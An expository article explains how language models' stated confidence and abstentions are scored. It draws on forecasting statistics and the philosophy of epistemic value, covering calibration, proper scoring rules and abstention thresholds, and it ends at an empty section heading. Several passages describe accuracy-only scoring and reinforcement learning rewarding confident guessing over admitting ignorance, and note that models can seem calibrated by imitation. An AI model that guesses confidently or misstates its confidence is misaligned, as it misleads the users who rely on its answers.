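# Scoring confidence and abstention in language models as epistemic value

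## Confidence, calibration and abstention explained

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. When asked a factual question, it can give an answer, give an answer with a probability that it is right, or decline to answer. Researchers score all of these outputs, and developers use the scores to compare models, to decide which design to pursue and sometimes as a training signal. Much of the theory behind the scores is older than language models and comes from the statistics of forecasting and from epistemic utility theory, a branch of philosophy that measures how good a belief is purely as a belief.

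### One question, followed through a model

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example question "Who directed Fight Club?" The text given to a model, such as this question, is called the prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A neural network then assigns every token in the model's vocabulary a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely that token is to come next. These numbers add up to 1. For this question, "David" should get a high number.

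The software picks a token from the list at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the network again. The next token picked is "Fincher", which completes the answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the picks favor likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At low temperatures it nearly always picks one of the most likely tokens, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often.

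So an answer is one sample, and the reader does not see the other answers the model might have given. Keeling and Street imagine a model that returns Fincher in 40 runs out of 100, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25. Any of those replies could be worded with complete confidence.

Experiments differ in how they ask a model for its confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a second message after the model has answered, "Provide the probability that your guess is correct", and allows only a number between 0.0 and 1.0 in reply. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) requests the answer and a score between 0 and 100 in the same prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model its own earlier answer and a menu of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".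 In each case, the model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates its answer. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and sampling selects, for example, "99" and then "%". This procedure doesn't require a separate gauge inside the network from which the model reads off the 99.

Last, suppose the prompt adds that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. The model could already produce a refusal, and the added sentence only changes the probability of one.

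### Where the probabilities come from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a large network repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. A formula called the loss penalises each prediction according to its distance from the actual next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's hundreds of billions of parameters, or weights, to lower the penalty. The statements in the text are not labelled true or false at this stage, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the network has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

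In post-training, developers adjust the weights further to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. They train the model on examples of good replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more initial training, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. The choice of score therefore directly affects how the model behaves. If a lucky guess earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, reinforcement learning will push the model towards guessing.

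### Credence, stated confidence and calibration

A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, however it is worded. "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "The director of Fight Club was Fincher" are two sentences that express the same proposition. Token probabilities apply to strings of text, so they are awkward to use as probabilities of propositions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability the model gives to Paris as the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all such wordings.

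A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1, that a thinker holds whether or not anyone asks about it. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" as an everyday report of a credence. Stated confidence is the probability of being correct that a model reports in its output when asked. This definition leaves open whether the model is reporting a credence.

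Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The standard illustration is a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each morning. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to set out increasingly strict tests. The weakest requires only that her average forecast over the year match the share of days on which it rained. A stricter test also requires the two to match on the days when her forecast was above some chosen level. Under the full requirement, which the statistician A. P. Dawid proposed in 1982, it should rain on about 70% of the days when she forecasts 70%, and likewise for every other probability she uses. For a language model, correct answers take the place of rainy days.

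Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Forecasts can also be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her forecasts lack resolution, which is the degree to which stated probabilities distinguish between cases with different outcomes.

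Pretraining tends to calibrate the confidence implied by a model's sampled answers. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they gave short or one-sentence replies. The researchers attribute this to the pretraining loss. If a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answers but those answers are right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower the loss, and pretraining should correct such an easily fixed error. Reinforcement learning on instructions systematically broke the calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before it answered. These results apply to the distribution of sampled answers. A percentage that the model writes out on request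 is a different quantity and can behave differently.

### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none included a request for context or an admission of ignorance.

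A model with well-calibrated probabilities can still state falsehoods as fact. Suppose its training text contains nothing about a certain person's birthday. The model should then spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. If it samples "September 10" and states that date as fact, the statement has a one in 365 chance of being true. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on hallucination from this sort of case. In a simplified setting, a calibrated pretrained model should hallucinate at a rate no lower than the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to the model as pretraining leaves it, and post-training can reduce the error rate by teaching the model to decline to answer.

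Calibration of the stated confidence figures does not measure hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that gets every question wrong and attaches "0%" to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignores the percentages receives only false answers.

Abstention means declining to answer, by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. Kalai and colleagues showed how much difference it makes by running two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling the models how the test would count errors.

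| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

OpenAI's own figures from 2025 show the same pattern, though the exact numbers differ (GPT-5-mini abstains on 52% of questions rather than 63.2%). Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, is higher for o4-mini. But when GPT-5-mini does answer, it is right about 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini.

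### Two aims, and what epistemic value is

Per hundred questions, o4-mini gives 4.6 more right answers than GPT-5-mini but also 56 more wrong ones, or about twelve extra errors for each extra right answer. Most people would consider that worse overall, but whether it is depends on how much a right answer is worth relative to a wrong one, which no fact about the models can settle. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. As Kalai and colleagues observe, this ranking is vague because it doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next.

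In "The Will to Believe" (1897), the philosopher William James distinguished the aim of gaining true beliefs from the aim of avoiding false ones. These aims conflict, since someone who believes everything gains every truth but also every falsehood, while someone who suspends judgement on everything, like a model that always abstains, never errs but learns nothing. Philosophers in this tradition give a true belief some positive value, a false belief some negative value and suspended judgement zero. The ratio of the first two values determines how sure a person must be before believing. Any scheme for scoring answers and abstentions contains such a ratio, even if its designers never wrote it down; plain accuracy, for example, sets the penalty for an error at zero.

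Epistemic value is the worth of a cognitive state or report in terms of truth and error, apart from its practical use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with the practical value of taking an umbrella, which depends on the weather and on how much one dislikes getting wet. The epistemic value of a belief about rain depends on the weather and the belief, but not on that dislike. The importance of the subject may still matter, since one may count a true belief about fundamental physics for more than a true belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park.

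Scoring language models can easily mix practical and epistemic value. Kalai and colleagues remark that inventing an acronym does less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift, and that overstating the limit on the lift's sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. These practical harms are good reasons to choose one penalty over another for a particular product. Good scores under such penalties show that a model suits the product, but it takes a separate argument to show that the model is also closer to the truth in a purely epistemic sense.

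### Held and elicited

Epistemic utility theory assigns value to states of mind, but a test of a language model can only score the model's output. It therefore matters how output relates to states of mind.

A woman on the train to work is 70% sure that she switched off the gas. She thinks about turning back, texts a neighbour, and would accept a bet on it at some odds and refuse at others. If another passenger asks how sure she is, "about 70%" reports a held credence, one she had before the question. People can also produce a figure without having held a credence beforehand. If asked how likely it is that Bolivia has more than 200 airports, she may well name a percentage, though she had no opinion on the matter a minute earlier.

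The "99%" that a model prints after naming Fincher is an elicited figure, produced by an elicitation protocol. The protocol is the whole procedure that yields the number: the prompt, the scale, the order of questions, the sampling and the reading of the output. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, for instance, sets the temperature to zero for the confidence question, uses a program to search the reply for a number, and discards replies in which the program finds none between 0 and 1.

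Experiments can test whether anything like the woman's 70% existed in the network before the request. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses. The network either computes its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or assesses the answer while producing it and stores the result for later retrieval. The paper's experiments, most of them on Google's Gemma 3 27B, favour the second hypothesis. A stored assessment would still be only part of a held credence, which must also guide other behaviour, such as the choice between answering and declining.

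Keeling and Street grant that an engineer who wants a warning label on doubtful answers needs only calibrated figures, whatever produces them. But the distinction matters when the aim is a model that is honest about its own state. Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who noted in 2022 that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual".

Two questions remain. The first is how to score an answer, a percentage and an "I don't know", given that truths raise the score and errors lower it. The second is whether a scored confidence of 99% measures a degree of belief that was already there or is the output of a protocol that might have returned 80% under a different wording.

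## Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a model answers a question and states a probability of 0.7 that its answer is right. Someone checks the answer, and a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a rule that a forecaster could not exploit by stating a probability she did not believe.

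### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier penalty for one answer is (x − y)², where x is the stated probability that the answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model's Brier score is the average penalty over all its answers, so lower is better. Stating 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. Stating 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 in either case, so a model that always states 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

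To see why this penalty favours honesty, take a forecaster whose credence is p and who is free to state any x. She expects to pay (1 − x)² with probability p and x² with probability 1 − p. Her expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², where p is her credence and x is the probability she states. Her choice of x affects only the second term, which is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating her credence. If her credence is 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.25 for saying 0.9.

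A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's actual credence gives an expected score, calculated from that credence, at least as good as any other report would. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score, as with the Brier score. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes honesty as "the best policy" under a proper rule. John McCarthy first stated the property clearly in 1956.

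The squaring matters because, if the penalty were the unsquared distance between x and y, a forecaster with credence 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1. She would do best to round every credence above one half up to 1.

The other common choice, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty of −ln x for a right answer and −ln(1 − x) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected penalty, −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), has its only minimum at x = p, so this score is strictly proper too. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty is barely higher, while the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2, and at 100% the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The public forecasting site Good Judgment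 Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The usual pretraining loss of a language model is also a logarithmic score, applied to the next token.

*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that the definition of propriety can also use the true distribution of outcomes in place of the forecaster's credence. A strictly proper rule then gives the best expected score only to a model whose probabilities match that distribution, so a developer can score a model's percentages without deciding whether the model believes anything. The argument about honesty, however, assumes a reporter who has one credence p before she chooses x, and a language model may not fit that description.

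### Three models and a hundred questions

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A states a confidence of 0.6 every time. Model B states 0.9 on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right. It states 0.15 on the other 40 and gets 6 right. Model C states 0.95 every time.

A's penalty is 0.16 for each of its 60 right answers and 0.36 for each of its 40 wrong ones. The total is 24 over 100 questions, so its Brier score is 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.105 for B and 0.3625 for C. C would have scored better with a stated probability of 0.5 on every question.

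The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split a Brier score into parts that explain such differences. Put all answers with the same stated probability f into one group, and let o be the share of that group that is right. By the algebra used above, with o in place of p, the group's average penalty is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Now average over the groups, counting each in proportion to its size. If ō is the share of all answers that are right, the average of o(1 − o) equals ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o − ō)². This gives

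Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The average of (f − o)² is the calibration term. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model and grows as stated probabilities differ more from observed frequencies. The average of (o − ō)² is resolution. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The remaining term, ō(1 − ō), is called uncertainty and depends only on the fraction of answers that are right.

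| Model | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| B | 0 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.105 | 0.364 |
| C | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 | 1.229 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, so the gap between their scores comes entirely from resolution. Someone using B knows which 40 answers to check, while someone using A knows only that about 40 of the 100 are wrong. The gap between A and C comes entirely from calibration. This is why *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a lower Brier score does not by itself show better calibration.

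Calibration is also much easier to repair. Anyone who has checked a sample of C's answers can turn C into A by replacing every "0.95" with "0.6". No such replacement can turn C into B, because C assigns the same probability to its right and wrong answers.

Weather forecasters in one town all face the same weather, so their Brier scores share the same uncertainty term, which drops out of any comparison between them. Language models can have different uncertainty terms, because the outcomes are their own right and wrong answers. A model that gets 95 of the 100 questions right and states 0.95 throughout has no resolution, yet its Brier score is 0.0475, less than half of B's. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that gets everything wrong and attaches "0%" to every answer, which gives it a perfect Brier score of 0. Comparing the Brier scores of two models that differ in accuracy therefore mixes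 how much they know with how well they judge what they know.

### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Researchers often want to measure calibration alone, and they usually do so with expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and find the absolute difference between the average stated confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.35 for C.

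Expected calibration error depends on the width of the bins. Suppose a model states 0.81 on 50 questions and gets 45 right, then states 0.89 on another 50 and gets only 40 right, so it is less accurate when it is more confident. With ten bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where average confidence is 0.85 and 85% are right, so the error is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and the error is 0.09. Very narrow bins add noise. If each bin holds a single answer, expected calibration error becomes the plain-distance penalty, and a model that states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.3 on each right answer and 0.7 on each wrong one, or 0.42 on average.

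Expected calibration error is not proper, however the bins are drawn. A model that is right 60% of the time can get a score near 0 by reporting 0.6 for every answer. On a finite test, this can even score better than reporting the correct probability for each answer. Suppose B's probabilities are exactly right and the outcomes are independent. Chance will still push the share of right answers in each of B's two groups slightly off, and B's expected calibration error will average about 0.036 over many repetitions of the test. If B reports 0.6 for everything, the deviations in the two groups partly cancel and the average falls to about 0.026.

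AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the opposite ability. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every cut-off. More simply, as Terven and colleagues also explain, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A and C both get 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie. B has 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,836 of them, and 528 are ties, so B's AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875.

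AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. If B replaced its 0.9 with 0.02 and its 0.15 with 0.01, its AUROC would still be 0.875, but its Brier score would rise to about 0.58. This may not matter to a developer who plans to rank answers and send the bottom third to a human checker, but it would mislead a user who reads "2%" next to an answer that is right nine times in ten.

### Accuracy as epistemic value

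An employer of weather forecasters has good reason to pay them by a proper scoring rule, but that only makes a low penalty useful to the employer. The claim that a low penalty is also epistemically good depends on a view about what credences are for.

Alvin Goldman's veritism holds that truth is the fundamental epistemic good. For credences, the corresponding view is that accuracy is the only basic source of epistemic value. A credence in a true claim is better the closer it is to 1, and a credence in a false claim is better the closer it is to 0. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, the philosopher James Joyce (1998) contrasts this with the standard for outright beliefs, which gives a false belief no credit for being close to the truth. Under Joyce's norm, a rational person should hold the credences that, in her best judgement, are likely to be at least as accurate overall as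 any others she could adopt. She has reason to hedge on most questions rather than move towards 0 or 1, because the worst way to be wrong is to be certain of a falsehood.

Joyce later distinguished this use of scoring rules from the economist's in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). He treats a score as a tool a third party can use to assess the quality of someone's opinions. The person being assessed need not be trying to minimise the score, and it applies to their credences rather than their public reports of them. Joyce's conclusion therefore applies to a test of a language model only if the stated probabilities express credences.

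Veritism has to explain why things other than accuracy seem epistemically good. Someone who fits her credences to her evidence seems to do well even when the evidence misleads her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, veritists can answer by deriving the rules of evidence from accuracy one at a time. There are accuracy arguments, for example, for matching one's credence to a known chance and for the standard rule of updating on new information. Christopher Meacham objected in 2018 that these derivations rely on different decision principles, which may be incompatible, and that some of those principles are not purely about truth.

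Graham Oddie raises a different objection, that most accuracy measures count how much credence goes to a false claim but ignore how false it is. The flag of Suriname has one star. If one person is certain that it has two, and another is split evenly between two and three, both give no credence to the truth. Adding up the squared errors over the three possibilities gives the first person a penalty of 2 and the second a penalty of 1.5. Oddie thinks the first person should get the smaller penalty, because two stars is nearer the truth than three. Jeffrey Dunn and Miriam Schoenfield have replied to him, but the measures clearly do ignore how false a claim is, and so does a grader who marks every answer simply right or wrong.

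### The dominance argument

Veritism holds that accuracy is good, and its supporters claim that it also explains why credences should obey the laws of probability, for instance why one's credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. The older Dutch book arguments for those laws show that a person who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. Joyce regarded that as a prudential reason to obey them and wanted a reason that concerned truth alone.

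Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that a claim is true and credence 0.6 that it is false. Whether the claim is true or false, one credence is 0.4 away from the ideal and the other is 0.6 away, so her total Brier penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If she had credence 0.5 in each, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The second pair dominates the first, meaning it is more accurate in either case, and she can work this out without learning anything about the claim.

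The result for this pair holds for any strictly proper rule that treats both statements alike, not just for squared penalties. Someone who gives the same credence x to a claim and to its negation pays the penalty for giving x to a true statement plus the penalty for giving x to a false one, whichever of the two is true. That total is twice the penalty that a forecaster with credence 0.5 would expect from stating x, so a strictly proper rule makes it smallest at x = 0.5.

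Credences in a claim and its negation can also sum to less than 1. In Joyce's example, a player reports 0.6 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation, and loses a fraction of a dollar set by the Brier score. She loses 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. If she had reported 0.7 and 0.3, she would have lost less in both cases, 9 cents or 49 cents.

The general theorem, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, covers every continuous, strictly proper accuracy measure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, any credences that break the laws of probability are dominated by some that obey them, and credences that obey them are never dominated. If it is irrational to keep an option when an undominated one is sure to be better, then rational credences obey the laws of probability.

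The argument then depends on the reasons for measuring accuracy by a strictly proper rule. Joyce's 1998 paper instead derived dominance from a list of axioms about accuracy, two of which Patrick Maher attacked in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2002). One of these says that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than both. Maher found Joyce's argument for this axiom invalid because it showed only that the halfway set could not be less accurate than the other two. Dominance does not follow for some measures that meet this weaker condition.

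Joyce accepted in 2009 that some of his axioms lacked good support, and he gave a different argument. Any credences that obey the laws of probability could be the only rational ones to have given some evidence, such as learning that they match the objective chances. A measure of epistemic value is therefore faulty if other credences score at least as well in every case and better in some, because it would permit a switch away from the only rational response. Similar reasoning supports strict propriety. Alan Hájek objects that some credences could not match any chances, because claims about the chances themselves may not have chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the objection might extend to mathematical and ethical claims. The argument is therefore strongest for test questions about ordinary random events and weaker for questions about, say, theorems.

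Another objection, from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, is to the theorem's force rather than its truth. They describe someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Her credence is 0.7 in heads, as it should be, and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, every pair of credences that dominates hers has a credence in heads other than 0.7. To escape domination by moving to one of those pairs, she must give up the one credence that matches her evidence. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, one of the main defenders of the accuracy approach, have both defended the dominance argument against this objection. The case is a problem mainly for those who think fit with the evidence has a value of its own. A veritist can say that the person in the example could also adopt 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails, which the known chances favour even though it doesn't dominate her present pair.

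### Many proper rules, different rankings

*Proper local scoring rules* notes that any decision problem generates a proper scoring rule, so there are many to choose from. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. When the ranking depends on the rule, it is unclear in what sense the higher-ranked forecaster is closer to the truth.

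This can happen with a rival to model B that also gets 60 of the 100 questions right. The rival assigns a probability of 0.99 to 60 of its answers, of which 55 are right, and 0.01 to the other 40, of which 5 are right. It separates right from wrong slightly better than B does but is overconfident in both directions. Its Brier score of 0.098 is better than B's 0.105, but its logarithmic score of 0.470 is worse than B's 0.364 because the logarithmic score penalizes its ten confident mistakes so heavily.

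All strictly proper rules rank B above A and A above C. A beats C because, under any such rule, a constant 0.6 has a lower average penalty than a constant 0.95 on a set of questions where 60% of the answers are right. B beats A because an honest forecaster's expected penalty, plotted against her credence, is a curve that bulges upwards under any strictly proper rule, as Waghmare and Ziegel prove. A's 0.6 is the weighted average of B's 0.9 and 0.15, so A's penalty lies on the curve and B's average penalty lies below it. Rankings can differ between rules when each forecaster has an advantage the other lacks, as with the rival's better resolution and B's better calibration.

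Some philosophers have tried to settle on a single rule. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the norm that an agent ought to minimise the inaccuracy of her credences, and they set conditions on inaccuracy that only the Brier score meets. Those conditions assume that the distance between credences and truth is measured in a straight line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that they give no reason to prefer this to city-block distance, which adds up the absolute differences between each credence and the truth. If exactly one of three claims is true, credences of one third in each have a city-block distance of 4/3 from the truth, while credences of 0 in all three have a distance of only 1. Someone certain that all three claims are false would then count as more accurate than someone who spreads her credence evenly.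 This is a good reason to reject city-block distance and want a strictly proper rule, but it doesn't single out the Brier score.

Waghmare and Ziegel accept that there will be many proper scoring rules and say that the choice of rule should suit the application. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, restates the mathematical basis for this, which is that proper rules are mixtures of simpler scores that each concern a single threshold for acting. Ben Levinstein has used related results to interpret accuracy as the average quality of the decisions that a credence leads to. On that reading, preferring the logarithmic score to the Brier score means taking a view about which decisions matter. The reading is coherent, but it makes epistemic value harder to separate from practical value. A claim that one model is epistemically better than another is safest when several proper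 scores support it.

The choice of rule is also a problem for the dominance argument. Aaron Bronfman pointed out that when someone's credences break the laws of probability, each legitimate measure may yield a different replacement. A replacement that is sure to improve her score on one measure may risk a very bad score on another, so she might be justified in keeping her credences. The objection does not apply to the pair 0.6 and 0.6, where all the measures that treat the two statements alike yield 0.5 and 0.5, but few cases are so symmetrical.

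### Cheap calibration

Model A meets Dawid's full standard of calibration by stating the same probability every time. Some philosophers have nevertheless proposed calibration as the goal of credence. Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony argued in the 1980s that credences should obey the laws of probability because only credences that do so can match frequencies.

Joyce and Teddy Seidenfeld objected that calibration does not track truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of a coin tossed 1,000 times that lands heads on the first toss and tails on all the others. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is perfectly calibrated, since one toss in a thousand landed heads. A credence of 0.993 is badly calibrated but far closer to the truth about that toss, which did land heads.

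Defenders of calibration can reply that this begs the question, because it assumes that a credence should aim at the truth about a single toss and not at the frequency. The reply is consistent, but it implies that A and B are equally good, though B can tell most of its right answers from its wrong ones. The frequency also depends on how one groups the cases. B is right on 60% of all 100 questions, but on 90% of the 60 that it marks as likely.

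Robert Williams and Pettigrew (2023) found a smaller role for calibration, as a test of accuracy measures. They took the idea from Frank Ramsey, who said that if someone must think the same way about every yellow toadstool, his confidence that one is unwholesome should equal the proportion that are. So if someone must give the same credence to three claims, of which two are true, a reasonable measure of accuracy should give the best score to 2/3. The Brier score does this, but the plain-distance score gives the best score to 1. Together with continuity and the requirement that the total be a sum of scores for single credences, this test picks out exactly the strictly proper measures. Calibration is then the best someone can do if they cannot tell the cases apart, which fairly describes model A. A does have information that C lacks, because it must have the right figure for its own overall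 accuracy.

### The number of opinions

All these comparisons hold the set of questions fixed. If the set can vary, a person can lower their total Brier penalty by having fewer opinions, because every imperfect opinion adds to it. For example, credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation have a total penalty of 0.50, compared with 0.52 for credences of 0.6 and 0.6. But someone with credence 0.5 in the claim and no opinion about its negation has a penalty of only 0.25.

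Averaging the penalty instead of adding it up removes this incentive but creates another, because the best possible average goes to a person whose only opinion is complete certainty in a tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not". Jennifer Carr began the study of such comparisons in 2015 and noticed that they resemble population ethics, where philosophers ask whether to add up or average the welfare of populations of different sizes. Pettigrew has since proved an impossibility result similar to those in that field. A benchmark that requires a percentage for every question avoids the difficulty, but if a model can decline to answer, the benchmark's designers have to decide how to score the missing answer.

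## Scoring the choice to answer or abstain

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one, so the score is plain accuracy.

### Why accuracy favours guessing

A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has no chance. Guessing never scores less than abstaining and sometimes scores more, so it is the dominant strategy. Kalai and colleagues prove the general case. If the right answer is among finitely many plausible replies, at least one of those replies has a nonzero probability of being right, whatever probabilities the model assigns to them. That reply has a higher expected score than abstaining.

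How much a model must know to gain from guessing depends on the question format. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess scores 0.25 points on average. On an open question, a random string of text is almost certain to be wrong, so the model needs some information, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, but any amount is enough. The same paper argues that when developers use such a benchmark as the reward in reinforcement learning, the habit of always producing an output carries over to tasks the model should decline.

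Exams for people have the same problem, and OpenAI lists several that have deducted points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT. The SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so a blind guess scored zero on average. A student who could rule out even one option could still expect to gain by guessing.

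### The threshold

A larger penalty demands more than that. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

from answering, and 0 from abstaining. Answering pays when p(1 + L) is greater than L, that is, when p exceeds the threshold t = L/(1 + L). Read the other way, a designer who wants answers only above a threshold t should set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t). The SAT's quarter point gives a threshold of 0.2. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (OpenAI's 2025 preprint prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

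Suppose t = 0.75 and p = 0.6. Answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain even though its answer is more likely right than wrong.

A designer can get the same incentives without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to grasp. If abstaining earns 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

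The three models of the previous section each got 60 of 100 questions right. Model A's stated confidence was 0.6 on every question, and model C's was 0.95. Model B's was 0.9 on 60 questions, of which it got 54 right, and 0.15 on the other 40, of which it got 6 right. Suppose each model answers exactly when its stated confidence exceeds the threshold t. At t = 0.75, A never answers and scores 0. B answers 60 questions and scores 54 − 6 × 3 = 36 points, or 0.36 per question. C answers every question and scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60 points, or −0.60 per question.

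| Model | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |

At a threshold of t = 0, the score equals accuracy, and the models tie. At t = 0.5, A and C tie because both answer every question. C's overconfidence lowers its score only when t is between its true success rate of 0.6 and its stated confidence of 0.95.

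### Coverage and selective risk

A policy of never answering scores 0 at every threshold. This is the always-abstain baseline, and C falls below it at 0.75 and 0.9. Two quantities determine whether a model beats it. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The score per question is

coverage × (1 − selective risk / (1 − t)).

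At t = 0.75, B has a coverage of 0.6 and a selective risk of 0.1, which gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36. Under this formula, a model beats the baseline only if its selective risk is below 1 − t, so at t = 0.75 it must get fewer than a quarter of its answers wrong.

Neither coverage nor selective risk is a sensible target alone. A model can reach full coverage by guessing whenever it doesn't know the answer, and it can reach zero selective risk by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest.

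In the SimpleQA results given earlier, GPT-5-mini had a coverage of 36.8% and a selective risk of about 57%, compared with 97.4% and about 79% for o4-mini. A penalty of just over a twelfth of a point per error, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.08, is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead. Under stricter rules, the same replies score below the always-abstain baseline once the threshold passes 0.43 for GPT-5-mini and 0.21 for o4-mini.

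### Chow's reject rule

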